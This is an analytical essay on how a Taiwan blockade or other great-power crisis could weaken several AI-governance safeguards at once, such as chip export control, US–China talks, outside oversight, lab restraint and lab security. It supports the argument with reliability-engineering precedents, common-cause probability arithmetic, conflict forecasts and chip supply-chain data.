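# How a Taiwan or Great-Power Crisis Could Break Several AI Safeguards at Once

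## What a common-cause failure is and which safeguards are at stake

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan arms and leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's leading-edge chips (those made with the most advanced manufacturing processes), and the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies depend on these chips. A military crisis over Taiwan would therefore disrupt the AI industry directly. It would also disrupt the arrangements that governments and companies have set up, or hope to set up, to keep very capable AI from causing a disaster.

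Suppose China blockades Taiwan, using its military to close the sea and air routes to the island. Chips stop leaving Taiwan, and nobody knows how long existing stocks will have to last. Washington and Beijing call off most of their meetings, including one on AI safety. US defence officials want the newest AI models, so the work now requires security clearances and outside inspectors lose their access. Managers at a company that had promised to hold back a model until it had better controls now argue that the country can't wait. Intelligence services that were already interested in the AI companies' secrets now have a wartime reason to steal them. Each step is uncertain and needs its own evidence, but if the scenario is roughly right, a single event would strain five safeguards within weeks.

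Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event causes several safeguards to fail. Here, a safeguard is any arrangement that a plan for the transition to very capable AI relies on to prevent disaster.

### Why backups fail together

A nuclear reactor has more than one system for each vital job, such as cooling the core, so that one can fail without causing harm. Engineers call this redundancy, and they use the term defence in depth for several layers of protection against the same accident.

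On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a lit candle to look for air leaks around the cables that entered the reactor building. The flame set fire to the seal material and the cables, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. The fire lasted almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It burned the cables for both the safety systems and their backups, disabling all the emergency core cooling at one reactor and most of it at a second (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). Operators had to make emergency repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely.

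Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, had three sources of electricity when the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck: the grid, diesel generators and batteries. The reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake brought down the power lines, but the generators were there to replace them. According to Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, written for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the tsunami then came over the sea walls and flooded the generators and some of the batteries. It also flooded the instruments operators needed to see what was happening, and three cores melted. Gil also reports the agency's finding that Japanese operators, regulators and government shared an assumption that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

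The shared event can be sudden or gradual. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish failures that a shock causes all at once from failures that occur over a period of raised stress, such as heat or vibration. A Taiwan crisis could cause both kinds. The closure of the ports would be a shock, and months of hostility would weaken talks and promises that had survived the first week.

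The common cause can also be non-physical, such as similar training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

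Researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. They tentatively concluded that many techniques share the same weak points, especially the ones that are cheap to use. In their example, ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance remains 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection. Their analysis covers methods for training and designing AI systems but not governments and institutions, to which the same question applies.

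### A formula with two states

Most real cases lie between full independence and perfect correlation. A simple way to describe them is to divide the world into two states, one with a crisis and one without. Let c be the chance that a crisis occurs during the period in which the safeguards have to hold. Each safeguard has one chance of failing if the crisis comes and a lower one if it does not. Then:

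P(all fail) = c × (product of failure chances in a crisis) + (1 − c) × (product of failure chances otherwise)

The formula assumes that failures are independent of one another, both in a crisis and outside one. Under this assumption, the collapse of talks during a crisis makes a theft from a lab neither more nor less likely, and failures are correlated only because the probability of each depends on whether there is a crisis.

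Engineers have used this structure for decades. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980), written for the NRC, works out the statistics for a closely related model by W. E. Vesely. In Vesely's model, shocks hit a system at random times, and after each shock every component fails independently with the same probability p. The rate at which any particular five components all fail is the rate of shocks times p to the fifth power, which has the same form as the first half of the formula above. Atwood mentions a report that 96 reactor control rods had failed to insert fully, possibly because oil had leaked past 96 separate piston seals. He did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed the reporter had missed a common cause. *Reliability of systems with dependent components based on lattice polynomial description* (2011) gives a more general version that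 allows for any number of states and averages over them. That would describe a Taiwan crisis more accurately, since it could range from ship inspections to a landing.

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not estimates, shows how much the shared cause matters. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 0.1, and each of five safeguards fails with chance 0.7 in a crisis and 0.15 otherwise. The chance that a crisis occurs and all five fail is 0.1 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.0168. The chance that no crisis occurs and all five still fail is 0.9 × 0.15⁵, or about 0.00007. The total chance that all five fail is about 1.7%, almost all of it from the crisis case.

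An analyst who knows how reliable each safeguard is on average but ignores the common cause would put each one's chance of failure at 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.205. Treating the failures as independent, the analyst would estimate the chance of all five failing at 0.205⁵, or about 0.04%. That is too low by a factor of more than 40, even though the averages are correct. The table repeats both calculations after three possible improvements.

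| Case | Multiplying the averages | Two-state formula |
|---|---|---|
| Five safeguards, as above | 0.036% | 1.69% |
| A sixth safeguard of the same kind | 0.007% | 1.18% |
| Failure chance without a crisis halved, to 0.075 | 0.005% | 1.68% |
| Failure chance in a crisis halved, to 0.35 | 0.014% | 0.06% |

Adding a safeguard helps much less than the simple multiplication suggests. Making all five twice as reliable in ordinary times, when people can test them and see them work, barely lowers the chance that they all fail together. In this example, that chance depends mainly on how they perform in the crisis. US nuclear regulation has also moved toward planning for shared failures. According to the NRC, designers of new reactors must assume that a fire in any one area disables all the equipment there.

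The formula should be used with care because it assumes that the failures are independent. If one failure in a crisis makes the next more likely, the true figure is higher than 1.7%. Failures could also offset each other, for instance if a chip shortage slowed the AI companies down just as their safety rules lapsed.

The other is that the formula gives the chance that everything fails, which is the right quantity only if each safeguard could prevent the disaster on its own. Some plans need several safeguards to hold at once, and a common cause makes that more likely than simple multiplication suggests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with systems made of several AI components, works this out for two parts. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure chances plus the covariance of the failures, a measure of how far they occur together. Positive covariance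 therefore makes multiplication too optimistic for backups and too pessimistic for a chain in which every part must work. In the example above, the chance that all five safeguards hold is about 40% with the common cause, while multiplying the averages gives about 32%. The common cause clusters the failures, which makes both no failures and total failure more likely than if the safeguards failed independently.

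Some of the safeguards are backups that can still work if others fail, while others depend on each other. Good security can protect an AI system even if the US and China aren't talking, but an international pause would need talks to negotiate it and some control over chips to enforce it.

### The five safeguards

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which the lab adjusts during training until the model performs well. The weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, which a government can count and hold at a border.

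*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists cooperation between nations, security at AI projects and the ability to slow or halt development among the things that reduce the risk of catastrophe. It describes control of specialised chips as a possible way to halt development. Four of the five safeguards below correspond to these, and the fifth is independent oversight.

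Chip control determines who can obtain large amounts of compute. The United States exercises it mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and relies on the cooperation of the few other places that produce either. Chips might also be used to check that states keep their agreements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would let rival states verify each other's compliance without exposing their secrets. Both uses depend on working factories and on allies who enforce the same rules, and the verification hardware also needs a rival willing to accept it.

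The US and China communicate through official government talks (Track 1) and unofficial dialogues between scientists and former officials (Track 2). Official talks led to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. Unofficial dialogue produced a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024, in which participants recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to help avert nuclear catastrophe. Both tracks need visas, travel and leaders who can be seen talking to the other side without serious political damage.

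Independent oversight means that people outside a frontier lab can examine its models and conduct and report what they find. Government testing bodies, non-profit evaluators and auditors do this work. They need access to the models, their own staff and freedom to publish bad news. A government can withdraw its support even without a war. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of the United States, which revoked a presidential order on AI safety and turned its federal safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has a different remit. The paper concludes that no one can assume a government's goals match the goals of safety.

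Restraint covers any rule, promise or pause that limits how fast or how riskily a lab develops AI. Legislatures set some of these limits, and labs set others through policies that make further development or release depend on safety measures. Restraint slows a lab down and costs it money, so it is easiest to maintain when the lab believes that its competitors are under similar limits and that a few months' delay will not be decisive. The labs' own policies may be vulnerable to changes in these conditions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that such policies are strong at controlling decisions inside one organisation but weak at adapting when conditions outside it change.

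Lab security protects model weights and research secrets from theft, and data centres from sabotage. Labs provide most of it, with some help from governments. It requires vetted staff, well-guarded buildings and time to find weaknesses before an intruder does. The caution of foreign intelligence services also helps, since in peacetime they have reasons not to risk exposure. Theft would damage the other safeguards too, because it would put more competitors at the frontier and make it harder for each of them to be cautious. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the present course, labs will develop advanced systems before they have defences that can keep out a state. If they are right, this safeguard would already be weak when a crisis began.

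## How a Taiwan crisis could begin and how likely it is

The two-state formula needs a value for c, the chance that a crisis occurs while the safeguards have to hold. Most published forecasts estimate only the chance that China will invade Taiwan, but a crisis could begin well short of an invasion and still do most of the damage that an invasion would.

### The dispute

Taiwan's government descends from the Republic of China, which lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and retreated to the island. Beijing offers Taiwan autonomy under "one country, two systems", which no major Taiwanese party supports. On 12 November 2026, President Xi Jinping again called for peaceful "reunification". He did not mention force, though China has never renounced it, according to *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). Taipei rejected the offer as submission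 to authoritarian rule. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, says only the island's people can decide its future. Beijing calls him a separatist and refuses to speak with him.

The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and says it does not support Taiwanese independence. As International Business Times UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* explains, that is different from opposing independence or accepting Beijing's claim. Chinese officials have pressed Washington to say "oppose". President Trump kept to the old wording when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least in the version Chinese state media published.

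The US refuses to say whether its forces would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter both sides, since Beijing can't assume that the US will stay out and Taipei can't assume that the US will come to its rescue if it declares independence. As of March 2026, Trump had not said what he would do (The Washington Times, 2026).

### Four forms of crisis

A quarantine is the mildest form. The China Coast Guard and other law-enforcement vessels would stop and inspect merchant ships bound for Taiwan, and Beijing could describe this as customs work in its own waters. It could tighten or relax the inspections from week to week, which would make a quarantine easy to sustain, possibly for months. A quarantine might begin without warning, because Chinese government ships already sail near Taiwan and Beijing would only need to publish a notice to start.

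In a blockade, China's navy and air force would declare danger zones, turn ships back and perhaps lay mines. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores no more than about two weeks' supply of natural gas, so electricity could run short within the first month. Shortages might force a quick settlement, but the blockade could last many months if the US and its allies escorted convoys through. Nobody has blockaded an economy like Taiwan's, so any estimate of how long it would last is largely guesswork. There would be little warning, because large exercises already put the necessary ships and aircraft in place. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that frequent exercises could let China move rapidly to a full blockade.

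China could also launch a limited attack, hitting a few military sites with missiles or seizing one of the small islands that Taiwan governs close to the mainland coast. The fighting could end within hours or days, followed by a much longer standoff. Intelligence agencies might see preparations a few days ahead but could easily mistake them for another drill.

An invasion would involve every branch of the Chinese military and could last months. It would also give the most warning, probably weeks, because troops, landing ships, fuel and medical supplies have to gather at ports that satellites can watch. China may be working to shorten that period. In November 2026 its forces practised landings in Dacheng Bay, 280 kilometres from Taiwan's main island, with eight civilian vessels that helped form a floating bridge about 800 metres long. Antena 3's *Imagini din satelit dezvăluie că China testează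 o nouă metodă de debarcare*, which relays the findings of a geospatial data company, reports that analysts saw no purpose-built bridging equipment. Barges that carry cargo for the rest of the year are a less clear sign of war than such equipment would be. An unnamed senior security official said the exercise was routine and was meant to practise taking small islands quickly.

A quarantine becomes a blockade once warships enforce it, and a blockade may lead to strikes if someone tries to break it.

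### The record from 1995 to December 2026

Visits set off two Taiwan crises after the Cold War. In June 1995 the US let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that July and again in March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. The US sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and Lee won the election. The crisis lasted about nine months, with long quiet stretches. Ships and airliners had to avoid the missile zones but could still reach the island.

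In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Within two days China had closed off six zones around Taiwan for live-fire exercises and sent missiles over the island. It also called off several talks with the United States. The main exercises lasted about a week, and traffic again went around them.

China heavily shelled outlying islands in the earlier crises of 1954–55 and 1958, but it did not close Taiwan's main ports or land on the main island in any of the four crises. This history supports the view that a crisis can pass without catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about the next one, because China's navy could not have sustained a blockade in 1996 and is now much larger.

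After 2022, exercises around Taiwan became regular. China named large ones in 2023, 2024 and 2025, most recently Justice Mission 2025 in late December 2025. In 2026 it held a larger, unnamed one. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard vessels across the region in early November, in drills that included simulated attacks on Taiwan's cities. About 70 vessels remained on 13 November. A senior Taiwanese official thought the involvement of ships from three of China's regional commands suggested that China was rehearsing a blockade as well as wider operations in the western Pacific. The official spoke anonymously and had an interest in stressing the threat. Beijing has described its aircraft carrier's part in the activity as routine and not directed at any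 country.

If that account is right, analysts can no longer rely on Beijing to announce a large operation, though the time of year still offers some help. Taiwan's defence ministry had said in October that it was watching for large drills by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as the usual season approached, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026).

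Air activity rose and fell over the same weeks. Taiwan counted 49 Chinese military aircraft on 3 November, the highest daily figure of the year to that point (ABC Color, *Taiwán detecta 24 aeronaves militares chinas cerca de la isla*, 2026). On 27 November, the day before local elections, it counted 30 sorties, some by strategic bombers (ABC Color, *Taiwán detecta un repunte de la actividad militar china*, 2026). In the 24 hours to the morning of 4 December, it counted only 11 aircraft, along with seven warships and one other official ship (Shorouk News, *تايوان ترصد 11 طائرة عسكرية و8 سفن تابعة للصين حول أراضيها*). None of this looks like the build-up for an invasion, but it is weaker evidence against a blockade.

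The local elections may matter more than the aircraft. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections. Another term for a party that Beijing won't deal with would give Chinese leaders less reason to expect unification by political means.

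### What the probability estimates measure

The most authoritative recent judgement comes from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March. It finds that Beijing's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion" in 2027, as quoted by Focus Taiwan, and have no fixed timeline for unification. Beijing would weigh the readiness of its forces, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention, and would probably continue creating the conditions for unification "short of conflict". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) adds that Chinese officials believe an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure.

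The US assessment that China is not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and the Pentagon's statement a few months earlier that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by that year may both be true (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). A military can prepare to win a war that its leaders have no plan to start. Some readers saw a reversal, but Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found none of the assessment's claims particularly surprising.

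According to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), China specialists told The Washington Times that the assessment's judgement on 2027 was faulty, and the public version did not set out its reasoning. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) criticised the assessment for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. This last criticism is the most serious for the AI safeguards, because the headline finding covers only plans for one form of crisis in one year, and neither of the crises since the Cold War was part of a plan to invade.

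*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay written in late 2025 or the first half of 2026, cites two forecasts from Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money. Traders there gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and about a 37% chance before 2030. The essay calls the first figure a bit high and mentions a personal bet against it. Both forecasts date from around the time of the US assessment or earlier, so they don't measure opinion in December 2026.

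McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* reported an older figure that is now only of historical interest: about 800 forecasters put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%. McGuire's own estimate was 25%. The Manifold number is also 37%, but this is a coincidence, and it covers only roughly four years. Spread evenly, it implies a risk of about 11% a year, compared with about 4.5% a year for the older forecast.

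The wording of the question matters as much as the period. The table shows how four hypothetical events would count under typical questions. Real questions have detailed rules that would settle the doubtful cases.

| Event | "Invasion" | "Blockade" | "Armed conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast guard inspects ships for two months, no casualties | No | Probably not | No |
| Navy closes the ports for a month, no casualties | No | Yes | Probably not |
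| Troops seize a small outlying island, dozens die | Depends on the rules | No | Yes |
| Troops land on Taiwan's main island | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A forecast of no invasion could be correct even if chip exports stopped for a month. The essay's author doubted that the Manifold invasion markets counted blockades and noted that other markets gave higher odds of a more limited conflict.

In January 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a survey of American and Taiwanese specialists. Most thought China was able to impose a quarantine or a blockade, but far fewer thought it was able to carry out an invasion. These answers are about capability, though, and a country may never use a capability it has.

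So c must be higher than the chance of an invasion alone, because it also covers any other event that closes Taiwan's ports or brings American and Chinese forces close to fighting. The illustrative value of 0.1 used earlier looks reasonable for a period of several years, and perhaps low. The evidence isn't good enough to choose between, say, 10% and 30%.

### Would the crisis be about AI?

A Taiwan crisis could begin because of AI competition or for unrelated reasons. In most AI forecasts that include a conflict over Taiwan, the conflict is largely about AI, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese leaders consider an invasion or blockade because the US has more compute. The essay argues that such forecasts assume AI will advance too soon for an unrelated war to come first. Many people expected AI development to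 accelerate sharply around 2027, but some of the same forecasters later moved their median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, into the 2030s. China's military build-up, Xi's age and the prospect of slower growth and a shrinking population could all lead to war before then, whatever happens in AI.

The argument about dates holds up fairly well, but the claim that leaders might not yet care about advanced AI has weakened. International Business Times UK reports that Xi proposed closer cooperation on AI safety at the Shenzhen meeting, and that three days earlier the Trump administration had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI computing power in overseas data centres. Neither step proves that either president expects AI to decide the balance of power, but both governments now treat AI as a matter for leaders.

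Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that AI competition itself raises the risk. The American lead in AI depends on chips from Taiwan, while US export controls have cut China off from the best of them. Stopping production there would therefore hurt the United States more, relative to China, than it once would have. If Chinese leaders believed the US was about to gain a decisive and permanent advantage, they would have a reason to stop the flow of chips. They would also have a reason to do it soon, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the most powerful AI chips, is building factories in Arizona. Once those can work independently, an attack on Taiwan will slow American AI less. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the factories were unlikely to reach that point before 2030.

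They qualify this claim because Taiwan's political status would remain Beijing's main consideration, China's economy was fragile, and corruption scandals had raised doubts about its military. Chinese leaders might also regard American talk of human-level AI as hype.

This argument draws on the older idea of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons to doubt that AI would provoke such a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it, an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving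 itself. They also expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis, however it started, more likely to turn into a war. This second claim rests on much weaker assumptions than the first, since it requires only that leaders already in a crisis trust each other less and see more at stake.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that China would seize Taiwan's chip factories for its AI industry. First, Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and would want it without any economic benefit. Second, Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at overseas foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs), including TSMC's. If China planned to seize TSMC's factories for its AI industry,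 it would be unlikely to reduce that industry's reliance on them.

This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture chip factories, but it doesn't address Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, which is about denying chips to the United States. If anything, it strengthens their case, because the less China needs Taiwanese foundries, the less it loses if they stop producing. On balance, AI seems to add pressure to a dispute with older causes, and there is no public evidence that it has changed Beijing's plans.

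The distinction matters because it affects when the safeguards would be tested. An outside crisis could come in any year, including one in which AI models are still fairly easy to control. An AI-driven crisis would be most likely when one side seemed close to a breakthrough, which is also when the safeguards would matter most. The two kinds of crisis can also merge. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers the possibility that leaders grasp the importance of advanced AI in the middle of a war that began over something else, and predicts little room for safety research or coordination after that.

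### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the claim that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. On this view, China would hold back to avoid losing the chips it buys, and the US would defend Taiwan to avoid losing its own supply.

The first explanation is much weaker now. Export controls already deny China many of the best chips, and the foundry proposal would reduce its dependence further. The explanation also never fully accounted for the peace, since China stopped short of war in 1996, when TSMC was a minor company.

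The American side of the shield is stronger for now. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that AI has made Taiwan more important to Washington, with one new Nvidia platform relying on 150 suppliers there. That should make US intervention more likely, and US intelligence lists the prospect of intervention among the factors Beijing would weigh. But needing the factories intact doesn't guarantee that Washington would send military help, since a war might destroy them whoever won. Fear of losing the chips could just as easily push Washington towards a settlement on Beijing's terms. The protection would also weaken as production moved to Arizona. The chip industry probably gives Taiwan some protection through the United States, but not enough for an AI transition plan to depend on it.

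### Other flashpoints

A crisis elsewhere could weaken some of the same safeguards. In the South China Sea, Chinese coast guard ships regularly confront those of the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States. A fatal clash there would threaten US–China contact first. If American forces joined the fighting, restraint and independent oversight at the labs would come under more pressure, and so would lab security as Chinese espionage increased. Chip control would suffer less, unless the fighting spread north to the waters off Taiwan. Those waters are close, and part of the Chinese fleet in the November exercise operated east of the Philippines.

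Japan administers a group of small islands that China also claims, called the Senkaku in Japanese and the Diaoyu in Chinese. The US government says its defense treaty with Japan covers them. Japanese firms supply essential chemicals and machines to chip factories, and Japan restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to China, so a conflict over the islands could disrupt chip control even if Taiwan were untouched. It would strain the other four safeguards in much the same way as a clash between China and the Philippines.

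War in Korea would endanger the supply of advanced memory, which AI chips need and which South Korean companies dominate. North Korea's experienced hackers would threaten lab security. US–China contact could increase, because Washington would need Beijing's help to end the war, or decrease if China entered the war as it did in 1950. American mobilisation would again put pressure on oversight and restraint.

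China would not formally be a party to a war between Russia and NATO, so US–China contact might survive. The other safeguards would be at greater risk. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is in the Netherlands. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the European Union's AI law sets some of the limits on labs. Governments at war might move the testers to military work and relax the limits, and Russian intelligence services might target the labs. McGuire and Ottinger also worry that a successful invasion of Taiwan could encourage Russia to attack another neighbour. Two of these crises could then happen at once.

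## What a crisis would do to the supply of AI chips

A crisis over Taiwan could shut down the factories that make most of the world's AI chips, whereas a war in Korea or Europe could deprive chipmakers of something they need. The effect of a shutdown on AI would depend on how long it lasted and how much the labs could do with the chips they already had.

### From design to server

American companies design most AI chips and pay a foundry, nearly always TSMC, to make them. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "No TSMC, no Nvidia". OpenAI also turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

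TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, at about 90%. Taiwan has about three-quarters of all contract chipmaking by revenue, including older and simpler chips (Mint, March 2026).

An AI chip also needs very fast memory right beside the logic. South Korean companies make most of this high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found in May 2026 that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Most of the memory goes to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which mounts logic and memory side by side on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. Contractors, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished chips into servers.

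| Step | Where most of it happens | What could replace Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nothing needed |
| Logic fabrication | Taiwan, about 90% of the most advanced chips | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Nothing needed while Korea is at peace |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Very little before the end of 2027 |
| Server assembly | Taiwanese contractors in several countries | Their plants elsewhere |

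Packaging limits what the new American plants can do. TSMC's first plant in Arizona reached high-volume production in late 2024, and the company plans six chip plants there, along with two packaging plants and a research centre (Michigan Public (2025)). In May 2026 only the first was operating, according to the Stimson Center. That plant made its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in autumn 2025, but the chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging. US-made chips were still being sent there for packaging as of April 2026 (The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*). Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* attributes the difficulty of copying Taiwan's packaging industry abroad to technical complexity and cultural differences.

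TSMC signed an agreement in October 2024 for Amkor, a packaging company, to do some advanced packaging in Arizona, but the capacity wasn't ready by June 2025 (TrendForce (2025)). Press reports disagree about when TSMC's own packaging plants will be ready. In one, construction starts in the second half of 2026 and production in 2028 (DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*). *TSMC Scrambles to Bring Advanced Packaging to the US* (Zuhair) relays a report that TSMC will convert a factory site and finish by the end of 2027. On either schedule, a crisis in 2027 would probably leave most of Arizona's AI wafers without a plant to package them. Intel does some advanced packaging in New Mexico and could take on part of the work, but every chip would first need testing on the new production line.

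Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer, and that Intel is expanding in Arizona. Neither could start making Nvidia's chips right away, because each foundry has its own manufacturing process. Engineers would first have to rework the designs made for TSMC, which might take a year or more. Jacobs expects the United States to have only about 10% of the world's chip output in 2030, even if every current American project succeeds.

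### Inspections, closed ports and war

AI chips are light and valuable, so they usually travel by air. A quarantine in which coast guard ships inspected sea cargo would not disrupt chip exports, at least at first. But it would threaten chip production, because Taiwan's natural gas and many of its industrial chemicals arrive by sea.

The war in Iran in 2026 gave Taiwan's chipmakers limited practice for the supply disruptions a crisis could bring. Chip factories need helium, and Qatar, which supplies about a third of the world's helium, halted production. Some Taiwanese companies paid more to buy it from American producers. Much of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas also came from the Middle East, and gas provides about 35% of its energy, according to Mint. Taiwan turned on coal plants that normally sit idle and had at least three months of oil in storage. One fund manager expected the chip companies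 to cope for a while, possibly through the summer, and to delay chips for phones and computers before the more important AI products.

That experience suggests that a loose quarantine would raise costs and slow deliveries without stopping AI chip production. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a blockade, because the replacements were still able to reach Taiwan in 2026.

Under a blockade, finished chips would pile up in warehouses in Taiwan once the airports closed. The factories run day and night, and each wafer takes months to pass through hundreds of steps, so a power cut can ruin many unfinished wafers. The government could cut power to households and other industries to keep the chip plants running after the gas ran out, but supplies of helium, chemicals and spare parts would still run down. A two-week blockade might do little more than delay deliveries to the AI industry.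 A blockade of several months would probably shut the plants, and they would need more time to restart after shipping resumed.

A war could cut Taiwan's chip production even if the plants survived. The machines need constant attention from specialists, including foreign ones from companies such as ASML, who would leave or stop coming. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that TSMC's advantage reportedly lies partly in knowledge held by a small number of people. If those people fled, died or refused to work under occupation, the intact plants would be worth much less. TSMC's Arizona plants would suffer too, since they depend on expertise from Taiwan.

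China could limit production at the surviving plants elsewhere by withholding materials. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths the industry needs (Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). In one precedent, Chinese exports to Taiwan of germanium, a metal used in chipmaking, fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Taiwan's AI chip output grew strongly over the same years, so buyers can survive losing a single material if they have other sources or reserves.

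### The chips already installed

If the ports closed, new chips would stop arriving, but data centres would keep running on the chips they had already installed.

Suppose installed compute normally doubles every 10 months, so that it grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, each year. A stock of 100 units would then reach 230 after a year. If a crisis stopped 90% of those 130 additional units, only 13 would arrive and the stock would end the year at 113. That is about half of what it would otherwise have been, but still more than when the crisis began.

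The 10-month figure matches an older estimate by Epoch AI for Nvidia chips alone, whose total computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. For all major chip designers together, Epoch AI found faster growth of about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Its latest estimate, published in *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026, is slower, with a doubling time of nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. This estimate measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The total stock should grow at about the same rate if sales keep up that pace, because recent chips make up most of it. There is some evidence that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't find it statistically significant and suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations.

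Chips also wear out. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts that keep them in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so annual losses are probably modest. The table uses a guess that 10% of the chips in place at the start of the year fail or are retired during it. In a crisis, repairs would be harder because many spare parts also come from Taiwan, but owners would have strong reason to keep old machines running.

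| Starting from 100 units | Normal year | Crisis year | Crisis as share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-month doubling, 90% of additions lost, no wear | 230 | 113 | 49% |
| 9-month doubling, 90% of additions lost, no wear | 252 | 115 | 46% |
| The same with 10% wear | 242 | 105 | 43% |
| 9-month doubling, all additions lost, 10% wear | 242 | 90 | 37% |
| 9-month doubling, half of additions lost, 10% wear | 242 | 166 | 69% |

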